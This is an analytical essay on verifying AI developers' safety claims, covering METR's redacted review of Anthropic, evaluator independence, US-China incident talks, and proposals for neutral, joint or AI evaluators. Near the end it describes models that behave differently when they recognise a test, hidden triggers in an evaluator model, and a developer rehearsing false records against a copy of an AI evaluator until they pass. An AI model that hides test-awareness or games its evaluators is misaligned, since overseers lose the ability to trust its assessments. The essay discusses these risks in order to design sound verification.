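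Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A competing company is one of those developers, and a rival state has several of them, so Anthropic has the strongest reason to hide the evidence from the readers who most need convincing. It has also withheld the evidence from friendlier readers. When a committee of the British parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company couldn't provide the unredacted report. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

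Mowshowitz repeats a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena evidence. That might satisfy Congress, but it would not reassure the Chinese government.

METR could reduce the problem slightly by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the unredacted report. If Anthropic released the full text years later, or showed it to an agreed inspector, anyone who saw it could check that it hadn't been changed. This would make METR more accountable for its judgement, but it wouldn't help a rival that has to decide now.

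The assessment also didn't test the arrangement very hard, because Anthropic broadly agrees with its conclusions, according to White. It would be a better test if METR found that Anthropic had broken a promise and the proof was in a document the company wanted to redact.

### Independence, staff and authority

Other American companies have promised outside checks too. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a deliberately light one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it leaves enforcement to the companies, so a rival can't yet infer much from a signature. Dario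 Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start".

Amodei earlier compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) criticizes that comparison on three grounds.

The first is independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. Gyges adds that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the research institute RAND. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, paid for that programme.

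Gyges also argues that METR is far too small, with about 35 employees compared with Anthropic's thousands. Unlike a bank supervisor, METR has no legal power, so Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

METR partly addresses this by disclosing its relationship with Anthropic. It took no payment for the November assessment, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also admits that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Readers can discount METR's findings to allow for these ties, but disclosing the ties doesn't remove them.

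Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Besides METR, it is working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has begun talks with more organisations. Several evaluators could examine more than METR alone and would be harder to influence all at once, but they would still be working at Anthropic's invitation.

An evaluator's authority probably matters less to a rival than Gyges suggests. A bank supervisor needs the power to punish because nobody else will do it, but a rival that has agreed to slow down can punish a cheat itself by speeding up again. The rival mainly needs reliable information. If Anthropic removed METR, the removal would itself be a warning, as long as METR was free to announce it. The number of staff an evaluator needs depends on the job. A few people can study one question in eleven weeks, but they can't monitor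 thousands of employees.

Independence is the more serious problem, especially for a hostile state. If the Chinese government doubted that METR was independent of the US government, it would care little about METR's independence from Anthropic. METR belongs to a consortium run by the US government's standards agency and to a California cybersecurity task force, and it works with the British and European authorities. Partnerships that might reassure a customer in London would do little to reassure a Chinese official.

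### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have only begun to talk about AI safety. On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and then announced that the two countries had established an AI dialogue. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent expected the next meeting in perhaps two months. The United States also proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but Bessent didn't explain how it would work.

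Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told the reporters that this could become the first US-China mechanism specifically for AI crises. It would need agreed contacts, emergency procedures and a shared way of classifying incidents. Sun sees it as an advantage that the two sides wouldn't have to trust each other's wider intentions first. But earlier direct lines between them haven't always worked. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts.

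A notification is also just one government's account of what happened. It might stop a frightened government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't show that the sender had reported every incident. Lim and Kok note that the proposal doesn't yet involve companies, even though an incident would often begin on a company's computers. Evaluators inside the companies could help by confirming what the government reported and noticing what it left out.

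### The Chinese objection

Dong Ting, also at Tsinghua, objects to how American companies and institutions now evaluate AI. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) argues that American institutions largely write the standards, American firms build the models, and access to those models depends more on political alliances than on safety records. From Beijing's perspective, evaluations built around these closed models can't be separated from the interests of the companies that own them. Dong believes terms such as "frontier threshold" have also become tools of industrial policy, because language that describes a real danger can be used to justify shutting out a competitor.

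This objection applies to METR's examination of Anthropic. An American non-profit examined an American company and published its verdict, but the company kept most of the key evidence from everyone else. If a Chinese company invited a Chinese institute to do the same, Washington would raise a similar objection. Dong grants that a Chinese promise of safety without outside verification would do little to reassure Washington.

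Dong proposes that scientists from China, the United States and other countries design the checks together without waiting for their governments to trust each other, as the Cold War powers did in arms control. The checks would have to continue after a model's release, since companies update models quickly and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Dong also wants more than one party to hold records that nobody can secretly alter.

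In November, Shih and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and European researchers, set out a framework that could support such work. They sort verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. Broadly, inspectors such as METR fall under oversight, zero-knowledge proofs under proof, and equipment such as network taps under infrastructure. They consider the three approaches complementary and warn that some mechanisms are much less mature than others.

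Combining inspections with technical checks would address a weakness in METR's position. An honest inspector who receives false records will report false findings. If the developer had to commit to its incident logs every day, it couldn't rewrite them before an inspection, and network taps could show whether it had left anything out. The inspector would then judge what the records meant. But the United States and China would still have to agree on an inspector.

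### A neutral country's institute

A government institute in a country on good terms with both sides is an obvious choice. Singapore's AI safety institute has some relevant experience, because it tested Google's Gemini in an enclave without seeing the weights. A neutral institute could examine both countries' models under the same rules and wouldn't depend on one company's goodwill for access.

The strongest objection is that either power could secretly pressure the institute. A small country depends on both for trade, and probably on at least one for its chips and its security. A private threat or a bribe could soften a verdict, and the other power would see only a report that looked like the earlier ones.

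The institute would also hold both sides' secrets, which would make it an attractive target for spies. Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that they got no sensitive information, but a national intelligence agency would presumably try harder.

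### Joint and paired teams

The two countries could instead form a joint team, whose American and Chinese members would look at the same evidence and sign a single report. Neither government would have to rely on outsiders, and each would have its own people present when the team chose the tests. This comes closest to the jointly designed checks that Dong wants.

The greatest weakness of an evaluation team drawn from two rival states is that it could deadlock. METR's staff work for the same organisation, and they still disagreed about what Anthropic's figures meant. Members of a joint team could disagree just as honestly, and they might also fear for their careers if they signed a finding against their own country. The team would then be least likely to reach a verdict when one side had cheated. Its members could more easily agree on a narrow question, such as whether a developer had logged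 every incident, than on whether the developer's model was safe.

With paired teams, each country would send its own inspectors into the other's laboratories, and they would report to their own government. No one could block an unwelcome report. This is the most direct answer for a state that doubts METR, because it would rely on inspectors it had chosen itself.

The developer would be letting in experts who work for its rival, and they would remember what they saw even if they took no documents. METR's team saw details of how Anthropic trains its models and where it expects to meet obstacles. A Chinese team with the same access could take that knowledge home. Choussat and Khoja, who favour mutual inspection, would reply that states can steal most of this anyway. If they're wrong, the side that is ahead has more to lose. Lim and Kok report that China is seen as slightly behind the United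 States, so Washington might accept paired teams for incident logs and safeguards but refuse to let them study training.

### An AI evaluator

The two sides could use an AI evaluator and delete it after each inspection, so it wouldn't remember secrets as a human inspector would. It could work inside an enclave at a jointly guarded site, read the training records that Anthropic hid from METR's readers, and release only answers from an agreed list, like an information barrier in arms control. It could also read far more than a human team could, and question staff in writing. Both countries could inspect the evaluator beforehand and test it on practice cases whose answers they already knew.

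An open model would be the easiest evaluator to inspect, ideally one weaker than the model under test that both sides have studied for years. The two sides could also run two evaluators, one built from an American model and one from a Chinese model, and accept a verdict only when both agree. Neither side could rule out a hidden trigger in the other's model, but a trigger in one evaluator wouldn't be enough to produce a false verdict.

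It is harder to stop a developer from practising on the evaluator. Both sides need a copy of the evaluator to inspect it, so a dishonest developer could privately revise its false records until its copy accepted them. If only one false version in 10,000 would pass, a developer that tried 30,000 versions would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding one that did, and it would show the real evaluator only that version. A human inspector is easier to fool in some ways, but the developer can't practise on a perfect copy of the inspector.

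The two sides could make the rehearsals less useful by having the developer commit to its records first. The rival would then send the evaluator secret questions that no copy had seen during practice. Those questions would need limits, so that the rival couldn't use the answers to extract the developer's training methods piece by piece. Even then, the evaluator could judge only the records that the developer loaded, so human inspectors would still have to walk through the building and ask the staff what was missing.
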